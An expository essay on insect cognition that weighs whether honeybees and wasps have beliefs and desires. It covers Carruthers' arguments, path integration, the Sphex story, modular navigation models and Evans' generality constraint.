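# Insect Cognition and the Lowest Level of Belief and Desire

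## What it would mean for an insect to believe or want something

Insect cognition is the study of how insects take in information, store it and use it to decide what to do. Much of the field is experimental work on bees, ants, wasps and flies. The rest is an argument among philosophers and biologists over how to describe the results, and in particular over whether any insect literally has beliefs and desires. For example, they disagree about whether a honeybee can believe that there is nectar by the lake, and want it, in anything like the way a person can believe that there is milk in the fridge and want some.

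The honeybee's flight home shows why people take seriously the idea that insects have beliefs and desires. After a winding search, a bee finds flowers it has never visited, collects nectar, and flies straight back to the hive. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), points out that the bee may never have flown that line before. In that case, it is not retracing a practised route, and it has never been rewarded for setting off in that direction from that spot. Biologists explain the flight by path integration, in which the bee keeps a running sum of the directions and distances it has travelled. The sum gives it a home vector, which is the direction and distance back to the hive. It remains an open question whether the bee in any sense believes that the hive lies that way, and whether a separate state, something like wanting to be home, leads it to act on that information.

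### Belief, desire and content

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), an encyclopedia entry, defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. What we regard as true is the belief's content. Desires have contents too, and a belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person wants it to rain on Saturday and another believes that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists doubting, hoping, fearing and intending as attitudes that people can take toward the same proposition. Debates about insects rarely go beyond belief and desire, so "attitude" here means only a belief or a desire, a state with content that helps to explain what its owner does.

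Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit: a belief ought to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Frank Ramsey described beliefs as the "map by which we steer", a phrase the essay *Belief* takes up, and a map can be wrong. If a bee has stored the feeder's location as north of the hive when it is south, the bee is mistaken. If the bee wants nectar and there is none, it goes hungry but has made no mistake.

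Beliefs and desires produce actions only in combination. In an example of Carruthers', someone decides not to water the new plants because they believe it will rain here today and want the plants to have water. The belief and desire lead to this decision together because both are about water in the right sort of way. If the person believed instead that the rain would fall somewhere else, or here but next week, they would probably water the plants. The person may also want to stay in and read a book, but on Carruthers' view there is still a fact about which desire led to the decision.

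That last claim is realism about attitudes, the view that beliefs and desires are distinct inner states that cause behaviour. Daniel Dennett rejects it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains that, on his account, an animal has beliefs and desires if we can predict and explain its behaviour well by treating it as a rational believer. Nothing in its brain has to correspond to them, just as no physical part of a chair corresponds to its centre of gravity. It is then almost trivial that bees have beliefs. The usual objection is that thermostats would have them too, since we can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and believing that it has gone colder.

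So the hard question about insects is a realist's question. It asks whether there are representations in the animal, where a representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour by standing for it, and whether those representations divide into beliefs and desires. (Realism has a cost of its own. Robert Stalnaker has objected that if saying "the dog thinks the cat is up the tree" commits the speaker to a state in the dog's head with the structure of that sentence, then ordinary talk about animals is far more speculative than it seems.)

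### Reflexes, fixed sequences and associations

Attributing a belief to an insect requires first ruling out simpler explanations of its behavior. A reflex is a direct response to a stimulus, like pulling a limb away from something that damages it. In a fixed sequence, an animal performs a chain of innate routines, each triggered by the result of the previous one or by a condition such as temperature or pregnancy. A learned association is a link formed by experience, such as the link between a smell and the sugar that usually comes with it.

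Stephen Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* groups reflexes and learnt responses as "response behaviour" and contrasts them with purposive action, which normally happens only when it fulfils the agent's purpose and which we explain by giving the agent's reasons. The contrast is useful, but association is hard to classify. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that some associative theories can capture decisions of the belief-and-desire kind. An animal that has linked an action with its outcome, and not merely a stimulus with an action, can choose the action because of what it leads to. Anyone who describes a behaviour as "only association" therefore still has to say what the animal has associated with what.

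Fixed sequences have the most famous examples, and both of the standard ones are wasps.

Carruthers himself contrasts the bee with an Australian digger wasp that builds a bell-topped tower that protects its eggs from a smaller parasitic wasp. He calls this behaviour "entirely rigid". The wasp cannot make even minor repairs, and it does not adjust when an experimenter buries the tower in sand.

The description closely resembles experiments reported in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith 1978), though Smith's wasps were much less helpless. Working at the edge of a farm dam in New South Wales, Smith made holes in thirteen of their mud funnels, and nine of the wasps mended the hole. The other four each built a second funnel on top of the first because they could not reach the damage. The inside of the funnel is too smooth to grip, which also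 keeps parasites out.

Smith's better evidence for rigidity comes from piling muddy soil around the funnel at different stages of building. The wasp builds a straight stem about three centimetres long, then a curve, then the bell. When Smith added soil while the stem was still going up, the wasp built higher to compensate. When he added it after the curve had begun, all four wasps kept building as if the ground had not risen, and the bell ran into the soil before they could finish. Smith concluded that each completed stage supplies the stimulus for the next, and that the wasps have no inherited image of the finished funnel. So nothing in the wasp seems to function as a desire for a funnel of a certain shape. But Smith denied that the order of stages was rigid, since wasps repeated stages when he broke their funnels back and skipped stages when he gave them a nearly finished funnel from another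 nest.

The Sphex story is better known. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and Dennett used the story for thirty years.

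Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, checked the original sources and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The forty repeats come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. A few lines later, Fabre described a second colony of the same species, where one wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials and its neighbours eventually did the same. George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, saw another species break the pattern after four to seven displacements. The popular book from which Wooldridge apparently took the story mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge left it out, so it was missing from the account that later philosophers copied (Keijzer's list of them includes Carruthers).

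The most careful version of the test is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to fifteen different positions around the nest. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Twelve of 31 is a large share, so the story has a real basis. But Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

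The cricket test also covers only one small step in a wasp's life, the rest of which is not very rigid. Jeremy Field and colleagues studied digger wasps on heathland in Surrey, and the University of Cambridge reports that the mothers remember the locations of up to nine nests at once and delay feeding the young that got more food earlier. They feed their offspring in order of age and, according to the University of Exeter, adjust the order if one dies. A wasp can apparently follow a rigid routine when bringing a caterpillar into a nest and still be flexible about which nest to take it to. Neither fact settles whether she has beliefs, and the cricket test can't settle the question for insects in general.

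### The size of an insect brain

Insects do all this with very little tissue. *Arthropod spatial cognition* (2020) reports that a worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons in a brain of roughly one cubic millimetre, with some 430,000 of them in the optic lobes, which process vision. For *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, Raji and Potter (2021) broke fruit fly brains down into loose nuclei, counted the stained ones and found about 199,000 neurons, again with around half in the optic lobes. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) gives a lower count of 139,255 neurons in the first complete connectome of an adult fly brain, a diagram of its neurons and the synapses between them. The companion paper, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, puts the number of synapses at around a hundred million, which is about the number of neurons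 in a mouse.

Two brain regions come up repeatedly in arguments about insect minds. The central complex, in the middle of the brain, tracks which way the insect is heading and steers its movement. The paired mushroom bodies link smells and sights with reward and punishment.

Perry, Barron and Chittka (2017) write in *The frontiers of insect cognition* that "the task that requires a large brain remains to be discovered". One of their examples is a computer model in which even a much simplified mushroom body stores a very large number of visual panoramas and navigates by them. If small circuits can do such impressive things, the size of an insect's brain is no reason to deny that it has beliefs, though impressive behavior is then only weak evidence that it does.

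### Four tests

The argument therefore depends more on how an insect produces its behaviour than on how clever the behaviour looks. Four tests come up repeatedly.

1. *Separation*: the states that carry information are distinct from the states that set goals. A bee that has fed still has the location of the clover stored, and stays in the hive anyway.
2. *Shared use*: one stored piece of information can serve several different goals. The same record of where the feeder lies takes a hungry bee out to it and a loaded bee home.
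3. *Recombination*: the parts of one representation can go together with others in new ways. A bee that can represent nectar at the lake and pollen at the wood can also represent pollen at the lake.
4. *Revaluation*: behaviour changes when an outcome gains or loses value, without retraining. A bee that fell ill after drinking lavender-scented syrup inside the hive would stop flying to the lavender feeder, without having to go there and taste it again.

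The bees in these examples are illustrations, not results.

Revaluation has the most settled procedure, which psychologists developed with rats and other mammals. In the version that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution, and then gets to have as much of one reward as it likes. If it now favours the action that leads to the other reward, the anticipated outcome, and not merely the sight of the lever, must be influencing its choice. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* calls the procedure pivotal for demonstrating goal-directed behaviour in mammals. Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when experimenters do not devalue the outcome enough,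 a goal-directed action can look like a habit. This is a particular worry with insects, since a bee cannot report how much less it wants the syrup.

Philosophers disagree about whether the four tests define belief and desire. Carruthers requires separation, and states with parts to which the animal's reasoning is sensitive. He takes shared use as evidence of such parts. He also accepts a weak form of recombination, in which *some* other concepts must be able to fill each slot. Philosophers who follow Gareth Evans require much more. Evans' generality constraint holds that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, and so on across everything the thinker has concepts for. Dennett requires none of the four tests. A sceptic could accept that an insect passes all four and still ask what the word "belief" adds to a description of the circuit.

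Most of the debate falls into four positions. Carruthers holds that honeybees really have beliefs and desires, because their navigation combines stored information with changing goals. Those who think belief requires concepts reply that a state is a belief only if the animal can recombine its parts far more freely than any insect seems able to. Others think that once we know how neurons turn sensory input into a flight path, beliefs and desires have nothing left to explain. The neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein make a separate claim, that insects have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a bee, whether or not bees have beliefs.

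## Carruthers' case that bees have beliefs and desires

Carruthers' standard for belief and desire is quite demanding. An animal has a mind in his sense only if it has belief states and desire states that differ from each other and from perceptions, and that are "discrete, structured, and causally efficacious in virtue of their structural properties". A state is discrete if the animal can acquire or lose it without acquiring or losing the others. It is structured if it has parts, and those parts must affect what the animal does, as the place and day of the rain did for the person with the new plants.

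Carruthers chose this standard for an argument in ethics. He thinks pain matters morally because the animal wants it to stop, so sympathy makes sense only for creatures whose desires can go unmet. He believes bees are such creatures, but denies that they have any direct moral claim on us. Other philosophers require more for belief, such as that an animal represent causes or be conscious. He asks them to show that our idea of belief includes the extra condition.

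Carruthers argues by elimination, so his case depends on his grounds for rejecting the alternatives. He considers two ways a bee might navigate without beliefs, rejects both, and concludes that the "only remotely plausible interpretation" of the data is that bees have beliefs. On this interpretation, some systems in the bee produce information about where things are, others turn its bodily state and circumstances into a current goal, and the two combine in a simple form of practical reasoning.

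### Association

Carruthers thinks bees clearly don't navigate by association, because they often act after a single exposure to a stimulus and foragers can fly home along a new route.

Learning from a single exposure is weaker evidence than Carruthers suggests. In *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón (2008) points out that neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, can also learn from a single exposure, and he cites work by Rolls and Treves that shows how neurons could do it.

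The new route is better evidence. A link between a stimulus and a response can only call up a response the animal already has, and a bee at newly found flowers has not practised a response that would take it home from there. Simple conditioning therefore can't explain the route, provided the bee really works out the direct line home. There is strong evidence that desert ants, which walk across nearly featureless ground, do this. Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, find limited evidence that flying bees do. After a detour, for example, bees' dances give the straight-line direction to the food but the length of the path they flew, whereas a proper vector sum would also give the straight-line distance. Egelhaaf and Lindemann think bees in places rich in trees and edges also rely on other cues and refine their estimates over repeated trips, so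 some new routes home may depend partly on familiar sights.

Association and belief also need not be rivals, since an associative account of how a bee learns a location leaves open whether the result is a belief. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) simulated a circuit in which sixteen neurons hold the home vector as a wave of activity, whose height encodes distance and whose position encodes direction. When the simulated insect finds food, a reward signal adjusts the sixteen synapses of a memory neuron until they match the current pattern. This is associative learning by ordinary standards, since reward changes the strengths of connections, but the neuron ends up storing a location that the simulated insect can later fly to. The memory neuron is hypothetical, and the review *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired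 framework for insect navigation* describes the mechanisms for storing, retrieving and choosing between such memories as speculative.

### Separate modules

The other alternative, which Rodney Brooks called a subsumption architecture, comes from robotics. It has no central system where information and goals are combined, only a set of modules that each run from sensory input to movement. Carruthers counts at least five modules that a bee built this way would need: one for scouting, one for returning to the hive, one for deciding whether to dance and then dancing, one for revisiting a food source, and one for reading a dance and flying where it points. Each module would have to compute directions and distances separately. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so he thinks it very unlikely that bees duplicate the computation.

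Bees do seem to duplicate some information about distance. Egelhaaf and Lindemann describe an experiment in which Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan flew honeybees through tunnels and controlled where the bees could see the pattern of polarised light that they use as a compass. In their dances, the bees reported the distance they had flown through all sections of the tunnel. When the same kind of bee went back to look for the feeder, it searched at a distance that counted only the sections with the compass pattern. The bee apparently keeps one measure of distance for dancing and another for its own flying, so the information it passes on is not always the information it steers by. This is far from five complete modules, but it weakens the argument that duplication would take too many resources.

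A more serious difficulty is that modules can share a store, so they need not duplicate anything. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a network of this sort to control a simulated ant or bee. It has a path integrator, a separate memory for the vector to each of two food sites, and a bank of memories that link landmarks to directions of travel. A small group of "motivation units" controls which memories are used. The units come in opposed pairs (forage or stay in the nest, outbound or inbound, site A or site B), and each unit suppresses its partner, so only one of a pair can stay active. The network uses the same path integrator on the way out and the way back.

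Does this agent navigate without beliefs? Cruse and Wehner call designs like theirs reactive, meaning that the agent can use a memory only in the context where it learned it. This is true of its landmark memories. The agent has twelve route landmarks, three for each of its four trips. A landmark learned on the way out to site A has no effect on the way home from A or on any trip to B, so these memories completely fail the test of shared use.

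With the food vectors, however, the agent can head directly for site B when it finds site A empty, although it learned B's location on trips from the nest. The network also separates information from goals much as Carruthers requires, since the vectors don't specify which site to visit and the motivation units don't store locations. Each vector is also discrete, because the experimenter can switch one off without changing the others. Carruthers was therefore wrong to think that a modular bee must repeat its calculations, but a modular bee that avoids the repetition has most of the features he was looking for. A sceptic who adopts this model has to explain why the stored vectors aren't beliefs. The most promising reason is that they may not meet the condition about structure.

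### One fact, two flights

Carruthers uses a pair of inferences to argue for structure. Suppose a bee has learned that nectar lies 200 metres from the hive, 30 degrees west of the sun.

- The bee believes this, believes that it is at the hive, and wants nectar. It flies 200 metres at 30 degrees west of the sun.
- The bee believes this, believes that it is at the nectar, and wants to be at the hive. It flies 200 metres at 210 degrees west of the sun.

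The general rule is that if the bee is at G, wants F, and believes that F lies a certain distance and direction from G, it flies that distance in that direction. The rule covers the first flight as it stands. For the second, the bee must first turn the belief round, by swapping the places of "nectar" and "hive" and adding 180 degrees. In each case what the bee does depends on how the parts of its belief fit with what it wants and where it is. (He doesn't suppose that bees have the concept of a metre. The bee's measure of distance, which comes from the movement of the scene across its eyes, only has to pick out roughly the same distances.)

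It is possible to get both flights from a single subtraction, with no step for turning beliefs round. Put the hive at (0, 0), and let the first number be metres towards the sun and the second metres to the west of that line. The nectar is then at (200 cos 30°, 200 sin 30°), or about (173, 100). The rule is destination minus present position:

- from the hive to the nectar: (173, 100) − (0, 0) = (173, 100), which is 200 metres at 30 degrees;
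- from the nectar to the hive: (0, 0) − (173, 100) = (−173, −100), which is 200 metres at 210 degrees.

The same rule gives shortcuts. A bee at a second patch, 100 metres from the hive directly towards the sun, would get the vector (73, 100), or about 124 metres at 54 degrees.

This is arithmetic, but it could still be inference. Subtraction is sensitive to structure, because it matters which location is the destination and which is the present position, and distance and direction each contribute to the answer. A navigator who does the same sum on a chart is certainly reasoning. But nothing in the pair (173, 100) indicates that there is nectar at the site. Carruthers' rule matches the desire to the right belief because "nectar" occurs in both. In Cruse and Wehner's network, the unit for site A lets through the vector for site A because a connection runs from one to the other. One could describe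 that connection as the way the network matches their contents, or equally as a switch that involves no content. It would help to know whether a bee that suddenly needed something else, such as water, could pick out the right location from several without having flown there for water before. A fixed connection would not easily explain that.

Another weakness of the pair of inferences is that the second flight may not use the belief about nectar at all. A bee that has just arrived at the flowers already has a running home vector. In the simulation by Le Moël and colleagues, the insect follows that vector home and needs the stored memory of the feeder only for the way out. When the insect recalls the memory at the nest, the memory neuron inhibits the output of the sixteen integrator neurons, and the steering circuit receives the pattern it would get if the insect were on the far side of the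 nest from the feeder. The insect therefore steers "home", which takes it to the feeder. There the running vector and the memory cancel out, and the insect searches. If it stops recalling the memory, the same circuit takes it back to the nest.

If real bees work like this, the record of where the bee is now serves both goals, while the record of where the nectar is serves only the outward trip. Carruthers could accept that change and keep his conclusion, because his test requires only that some stored information serve more than one goal. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) also gives him some support. It reports that walking bumblebees transfer several vectors to long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place to head home, which shows that a lasting record can guide a homeward trip. His original example holds only if the same record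 also guides the outward trip.

### The bees that wait for news

Carruthers considers an objection along these lines. A waggle dance indicates a distance and a direction, but not what is there. The bees that follow the dance learn this by sampling what the dancer has brought back. So perhaps the taste of nectar simply triggers a routine for flying the indicated distance and direction, and no state in the bee represents nectar as being at a place.

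His first reply is that bees weigh a food source's value against its distance. They dance less for weak syrup than for strong, and less for the farther of two equally good sources, and followers ignore even rich sources that are too distant. He also cites still disputed reports that followers ignored dances indicating a boat in the middle of a lake. So bees must combine information about value with information about distance. That seems right, but a bee could combine the two as quantities, with distance counting against sweetness, without representing nectar at a location.

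His second reply rests on an observation by the biologist Thomas Seeley. A group of bees had been foraging at a site that ran out near the end of the day. The next morning, a few of them checked the site from time to time. The rest waited on the dance floor, the part of the comb where foragers dance, and attended to the dances there without following any to other sites. They began foraging again only when they met a dance for their own site, which happened after the flowers had opened in the morning sun or the experimenter had refilled the feeder.

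Each bee seems to have compared the location in the dance with one it remembered. If sampling nectar were enough to make a follower fly in the direction of the dance, these bees would have left with the first good dancer they met. Carruthers describes the waiting bee as believing that nectar *was* 200 metres from the hive in a certain direction, and the dance as changing that belief to the present tense. The bee therefore represents time as well as place.

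The observation is good evidence for separation. The bee keeps information about a location overnight without acting on it, waiting for news about that location. The claim about tense is stronger than it needs to be. An empty feeder might suppress the stored vector, and a matching dance might release it, without the bee representing "yesterday". The observation as Carruthers reports it also doesn't rule out smell. The dancer's load could carry the scent of the old flowers, and a follower that recognised the scent might fly to the place it remembered without reading the dance. It would still be using a stored location, however, because of what it had learned was there.

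The overnight wait also means that the bee can't store the direction simply as an angle from the sun, which moves. Carruthers notes that bees must keep updating the angle through the day. (In his example it grows from 30 to 40 degrees west of the sun in the hour after midday. It would in fact shrink, because the sun is moving west.)

### The objection from plants

Calvo Garzón objects to an earlier article in which Carruthers set the same conditions. He thinks the word "structured" implies a particular theory of how minds work, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On that theory, thinking manipulates symbols, as logic does, and the symbol for nectar is the same whether it occurs in a thought about the lake or a thought about the wood. Neural networks can do without such symbols. They spread each piece of information over many connections, and each connection carries a little of many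 pieces.

Calvo Garzón's main example is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained on an artificial language. In training, the word "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. When Elman gave the network "the girl talks to", it still predicted "boy" as a possible next word, because in other positions "boy" had appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "man" and "woman". The network behaved as if it had a rule about nouns, although it stored no such rule. Calvo Garzón concludes that Carruthers is not entitled to require symbols, and proposes a looser condition that allows beliefs and desires to be spread out and superimposed.

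He then argues that plants meet the looser condition. The leaves of some species turn during the night to face the point where the sun will rise, and they keep doing so for up to four days without following the sun by day. He compares this with honeybees, which can estimate where the sun will be at times of day when they have never seen it. If the bee's inner state stands in for the sun's course, the leaf's state seems to as well. He concludes only that if bees have minds, so do plants. Readers may accept minds in plants, give up minds in bees, or find a reason to say that only the bee's state represents anything.

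The first half of the objection attacks a view Carruthers doesn't hold. In a note to the 2007 paper, he says that thoughts need not have the structure of sentences, and that mental maps and models can have parts too. In *Introduction and Background Assumptions* (2025), the first chapter of his book *Explaining our Actions*, he repeats that the mind needs structured physical symbols "of some sort". For example, the simulated home vector is spread over sixteen neurons, yet its distance and direction vary independently, and the steering circuit responds to each.

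Calvo Garzón makes a stronger objection when he says that Carruthers never explained what makes an inner state a representation. The 2025 chapter gives an explanation, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Roughly, a state represents something if it carries information about it and if the processes that use the state came to work as they do, through evolution or learning, because of that information. This account is unlikely to exclude the leaf, because something in the plant carries information about where the sun will rise, and natural selection presumably kept the mechanism for that reason.

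The leaf fails for a different reason. Even the looser condition requires both belief states and desire states, and the leaf example shows only stored information. The plant uses whatever it stores about the sunrise to face the sunrise. It has no second goal that could draw on the same information, and there is no sign of a state that could change while the information stayed the same, as the bee's goal changes when it has filled up with nectar. Calvo Garzón infers that a plant has beliefs and desires because it represents something while out of contact with it, but this inference overlooks the separation between beliefs and desires. A botanist could still revive the objection by finding a plant that uses the same stored fact in different ways depending on its needs. Roots would be a place to look, since Calvo Garzón mentions that they adjust their growth to competitors and to future supplies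 of water and minerals.

### Belief and desire in the 2025 book

In *Explaining our Actions*, which is mostly about people, Carruthers uses cognitive science to try to correct the ordinary picture of belief and desire. He still thinks it is surely a mistake to be reluctant to credit "spiders and other animals" with attitudes or simple practical reasoning. But he has changed his account of what attitudes are, and this affects the argument about bees.

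Carruthers treats beliefs as stored information of at least two kinds: episodic memory, for particular events, and semantic memory, for facts about things and kinds of things. In *Belief and Knowledge*, a post summarising part of the book, he argues that much of what philosophers call belief is something else. A juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty has often formed an intention, a commitment to think and act as if he were. This helps the case for bee beliefs, since an animal that never makes up its mind this way may still have beliefs in the basic sense. It isn't obvious whether a bee's memory of a feeder would count as episodic or semantic, though the account leaves room for other kinds.

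On Carruthers' account, beliefs also don't have to be things one can report with a sentence. Many are what psychologists call analog magnitudes, inner quantities that rise and fall with some quantity in the world, as the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. He says many foraging animals estimate how fast a site yields food by dividing roughly how much they have collected by roughly how long it took. He also says scientists have found analog representations of likelihood in almost all the animals they have studied. The animal combines these with representations of value to get an expected value, and chooses accordingly. In a made-up example, a patch worth 8 with a 50 per cent chance of nectar has an expected value of 4, and a patch worth 5 with a 90 per cent chance has an expected value of 4.5, so the animal would choose the poorer but more reliable patch. On this account, the animal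 believes that nectar in the first patch is about as likely as not, rather than half-believing that it is there.

The sources Carruthers cites for likelihood include a textbook on foraging and a study of people and mice, so extending the claim to insects needs separate evidence. One proposed explanation of ant behaviour does give likelihood a role. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, ants that found one food site empty took a new shortcut to another. Vectors for both sites may be active from the start of the trip, with the vector for the empty site given less weight as the search there continues and food becomes less probable.

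His account of desire has changed more. In *Pleasure and Desire*, another of the posts, Carruthers argues that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation, where pleasure is itself an estimate of how good the thing is for the animal. (He allows that such pleasure can be unconscious.) A desire can therefore be correct or incorrect, like a belief. The world has to be made to match the intention or goal that results from the decision. On the usual view, desires themselves have that direction of fit. The 2007 paper did not separate desires from goals. The states he then called the bee's desires were its current goals, such as nectar or the hive, and he used them to show that the bee had a belief-desire psychology. By his later standard, a bee with stored locations and a switch between "outbound" and "inbound" would have beliefs and goals, but no desires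 unless it also represented how good the nectar would be.

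## The objection that insects lack concepts

Carruthers holds that a bee can believe there is nectar 200 metres from the hive, and that one part of this belief represents nectar. Many philosophers think the parts of a belief have to be concepts. They say a bee has a concept of nectar only if it can use that concept in thoughts quite unlike the one that takes it to the feeder. A bee that can't do this may still have states that carry useful information, but on this view those states aren't beliefs.

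This objection usually rests on Gareth Evans' generality constraint. Evans held that thinking the lake is cold takes two separable abilities, one for thinking about the lake and one for thinking of something as cold. Someone who has both abilities and can also think about soup and depth should be able to think that the soup is cold and that the lake is deep. If they couldn't, there would be little reason to say that their original thought had a part about the lake, since it might be a single, unstructured response to cold lakes.

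The constraint therefore seems able to separate thinking about something from merely reacting to it. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, mentions pigeons that learn to sort pictures into trees and people. The pigeons may only be grouping pictures that look alike, without being able to conclude anything about trees.

Clapp and Duhau explain in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that Evans set the generality constraint as a condition on theories of human thought, not as a test for animals, and that other philosophers later turned it into a criterion for having concepts at all. Evans also thought that a predicate has to suit its subject, so the constraint probably doesn't require people to be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. And he conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that human thought only approximates.

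How hard the constraint is to meet depends on what counts as thinking a thought. Most people know roughly what it means to say that Obama passed the health care bill. "The health care bill passed Obama" is also grammatical, but without context we have no idea what would make it true. If thinking a thought requires knowing what would make it true, people fail a strict version of the constraint too. If it requires only recognising a well-formed combination, the constraint is easy to meet, but meeting it shows much less about the mind.

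### What a bee can combine

Evans pictured the thought that *a* is F as the point where two series cross. One series keeps the subject and changes the predicate, and the other keeps the predicate and changes the subject. That makes a grid, and part of a bee's grid might look like this:

| | Distance outside the hive | Direction from the sun | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
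| Water | Yes | Yes | Open |
| New nest site | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Hive | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Brood chamber | Apparently not | Apparently not | Open |

Bees dance for water as well as nectar. Scouts looking for a new home weigh a site's distance, cavity size, dampness and other features, and they inspect sites that other scouts have danced for. The "perhaps" refers to the foragers that waited overnight for news of their old site. Carruthers takes these foragers to represent nectar as having *been* there. "Open" marks combinations for which he offers no evidence either way.

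The bottom row comes from one of Carruthers' own examples. A bee may be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees steer by the sun outside and by gravity and smell in the dark of the hive, and they may have no way to combine the two kinds of spatial information in a single thought.

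A bee might have learned each combination separately, so its success with several combinations is weaker evidence of recombination than it seems. Dances that indicate distance and direction provide better evidence. The angle of a dance, which indicates direction, and the number of waggles, which indicates distance, vary independently. A bee that can follow dances for 200 metres at 30 degrees and 500 metres at 80 degrees can therefore presumably also follow one for 500 metres at 30 degrees.

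### The strong and weak readings

Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the constraint. Two of them matter most for insects:

- Strong: if a creature can think that *a* is F, it could also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for *every* other concept G and *b* that it could have.
- Weak: the same, but only for *some* other concepts G and *b*.

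The strong version requires far more than the weak one. A mind with ten concepts of things and ten of properties has 100 possible simple thoughts, and the strong version requires all of them. The weak version requires only that, for each thought the creature can have, it can also think of the same thing with another property and of another thing with the same property. A mind could meet this requirement with only 20 of the 100 thoughts if its concepts were split into five groups, each with two things and two properties that combine only with each other.

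Carruthers accepts the weak version because it gives us a reason to believe that a creature's thoughts have parts. He rejects the strong one because he thinks full recombination comes from a special human ability, creative supposition, which lets us combine any concept we have with any other. For example, a child supposes that a banana is a telephone, then makes dialling movements and talks as if Grandma had answered. Adults suppose that they will act in a certain way and work out what would follow.

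He then argues that supposition must have evolved after minds did, because it is useful only to a creature that already has beliefs, draws conclusions from them and plans. So supposition can't be what makes something a mind. In the 2009 chapter he goes further and says that distinctively human thinking contains "mere faux-thoughts" by comparison with the thinking we share with other animals.

This argument won't persuade someone who accepts Evans' view. They can agree that stored information, goals and simple planning came before supposition, and still deny that the earlier states were thoughts. But the argument does establish that some of what we use beliefs to explain doesn't require free recombination. A creature without that ability could still take account of where the food is and what it needs.

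### Concepts inside separate systems

Carruthers thinks that animal minds consist largely of specialised systems, each with its own information and its own way of representing it, though he rejects the idea that a bee is a bundle of modules that each run from the senses to movement. Aguilera Dreyse grants this account of animal minds and argues that it implies that bees lack concepts.

Aguilera Dreyse's main example is the hive. A bee has one system for navigating outside the hive and another for navigating inside it, and both need to represent the hive. He supposes that only the outside system can represent blue and only the inside system can represent the smell of wax. The bee would then have to be outside to think that the hive is blue, and inside to think that it smells of wax. This raises the question of whether the bee has one concept of a hive or two.

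Both states refer to hives, but Aguilera Dreyse thinks a shared reference isn't enough. On the theory of mind he and Carruthers start from, a concept also has a form in which the mind represents the thing, and a role in reasoning. For example, a person may think about drinking when they think of something as *water*, but about chemistry when they think of it as *H2O*. The two hive states differ in both form and role, and nothing in the bee keeps their roles consistent. He suggests that language may keep them consistent in people. Carruthers answers that a bee may have several inner languages, one for each system. Aguilera Dreyse replies that if a creature thinks about hives in radically different ways, we may doubt that it has the concept of a hive "in any relevant sense".

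He uses a second invented example against the weak constraint. One of a bee's systems recognises flowers and can represent yellow flowers, while another navigates and can represent a yellow hive. The bee meets the weak constraint because it combines yellow with two subjects. But if each system represents yellow in its own way, the bee has exercised two different abilities, whereas Evans wanted the *same* ability in both thoughts. A hard-wired device with a few combinable parts would also meet the weak constraint, even though its parts could never function outside their fixed roles.

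The last point is correct. A garden sprinkler that accepts any start time with any duration has states with recombinable parts. But Carruthers also requires separate belief and desire states, so the sprinkler isn't a counterexample to his whole account.

The argument about the hive requires the bee's systems to be largely isolated from one another, but some spatial information passes between those it uses inside the hive and those it uses outside. A bee dances in the dark on a vertical comb, and the angle between its dance and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. A follower therefore learns a direction relative to gravity inside the hive and flies it relative to the sun outside. The foragers that waited for news also seem to have compared a dance with a location they remembered from their own flights. This transfer may be a single fixed conversion, which would not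 give the bee a general way to combine what it knows inside with what it knows outside, but it makes the brood chamber example less secure than either side assumes.

Clapp and Duhau think the example also fails because the constraint covers only combinations that are grammatical in the creature's own system of representation. If bees represent the inside and the outside of the hive in separate systems, "nectar north of the brood chamber" is not well formed in either system, much as "north of Tuesday" isn't in English. On this reading, even the strong constraint does not require bees to be able to think it, and so does not exclude them.

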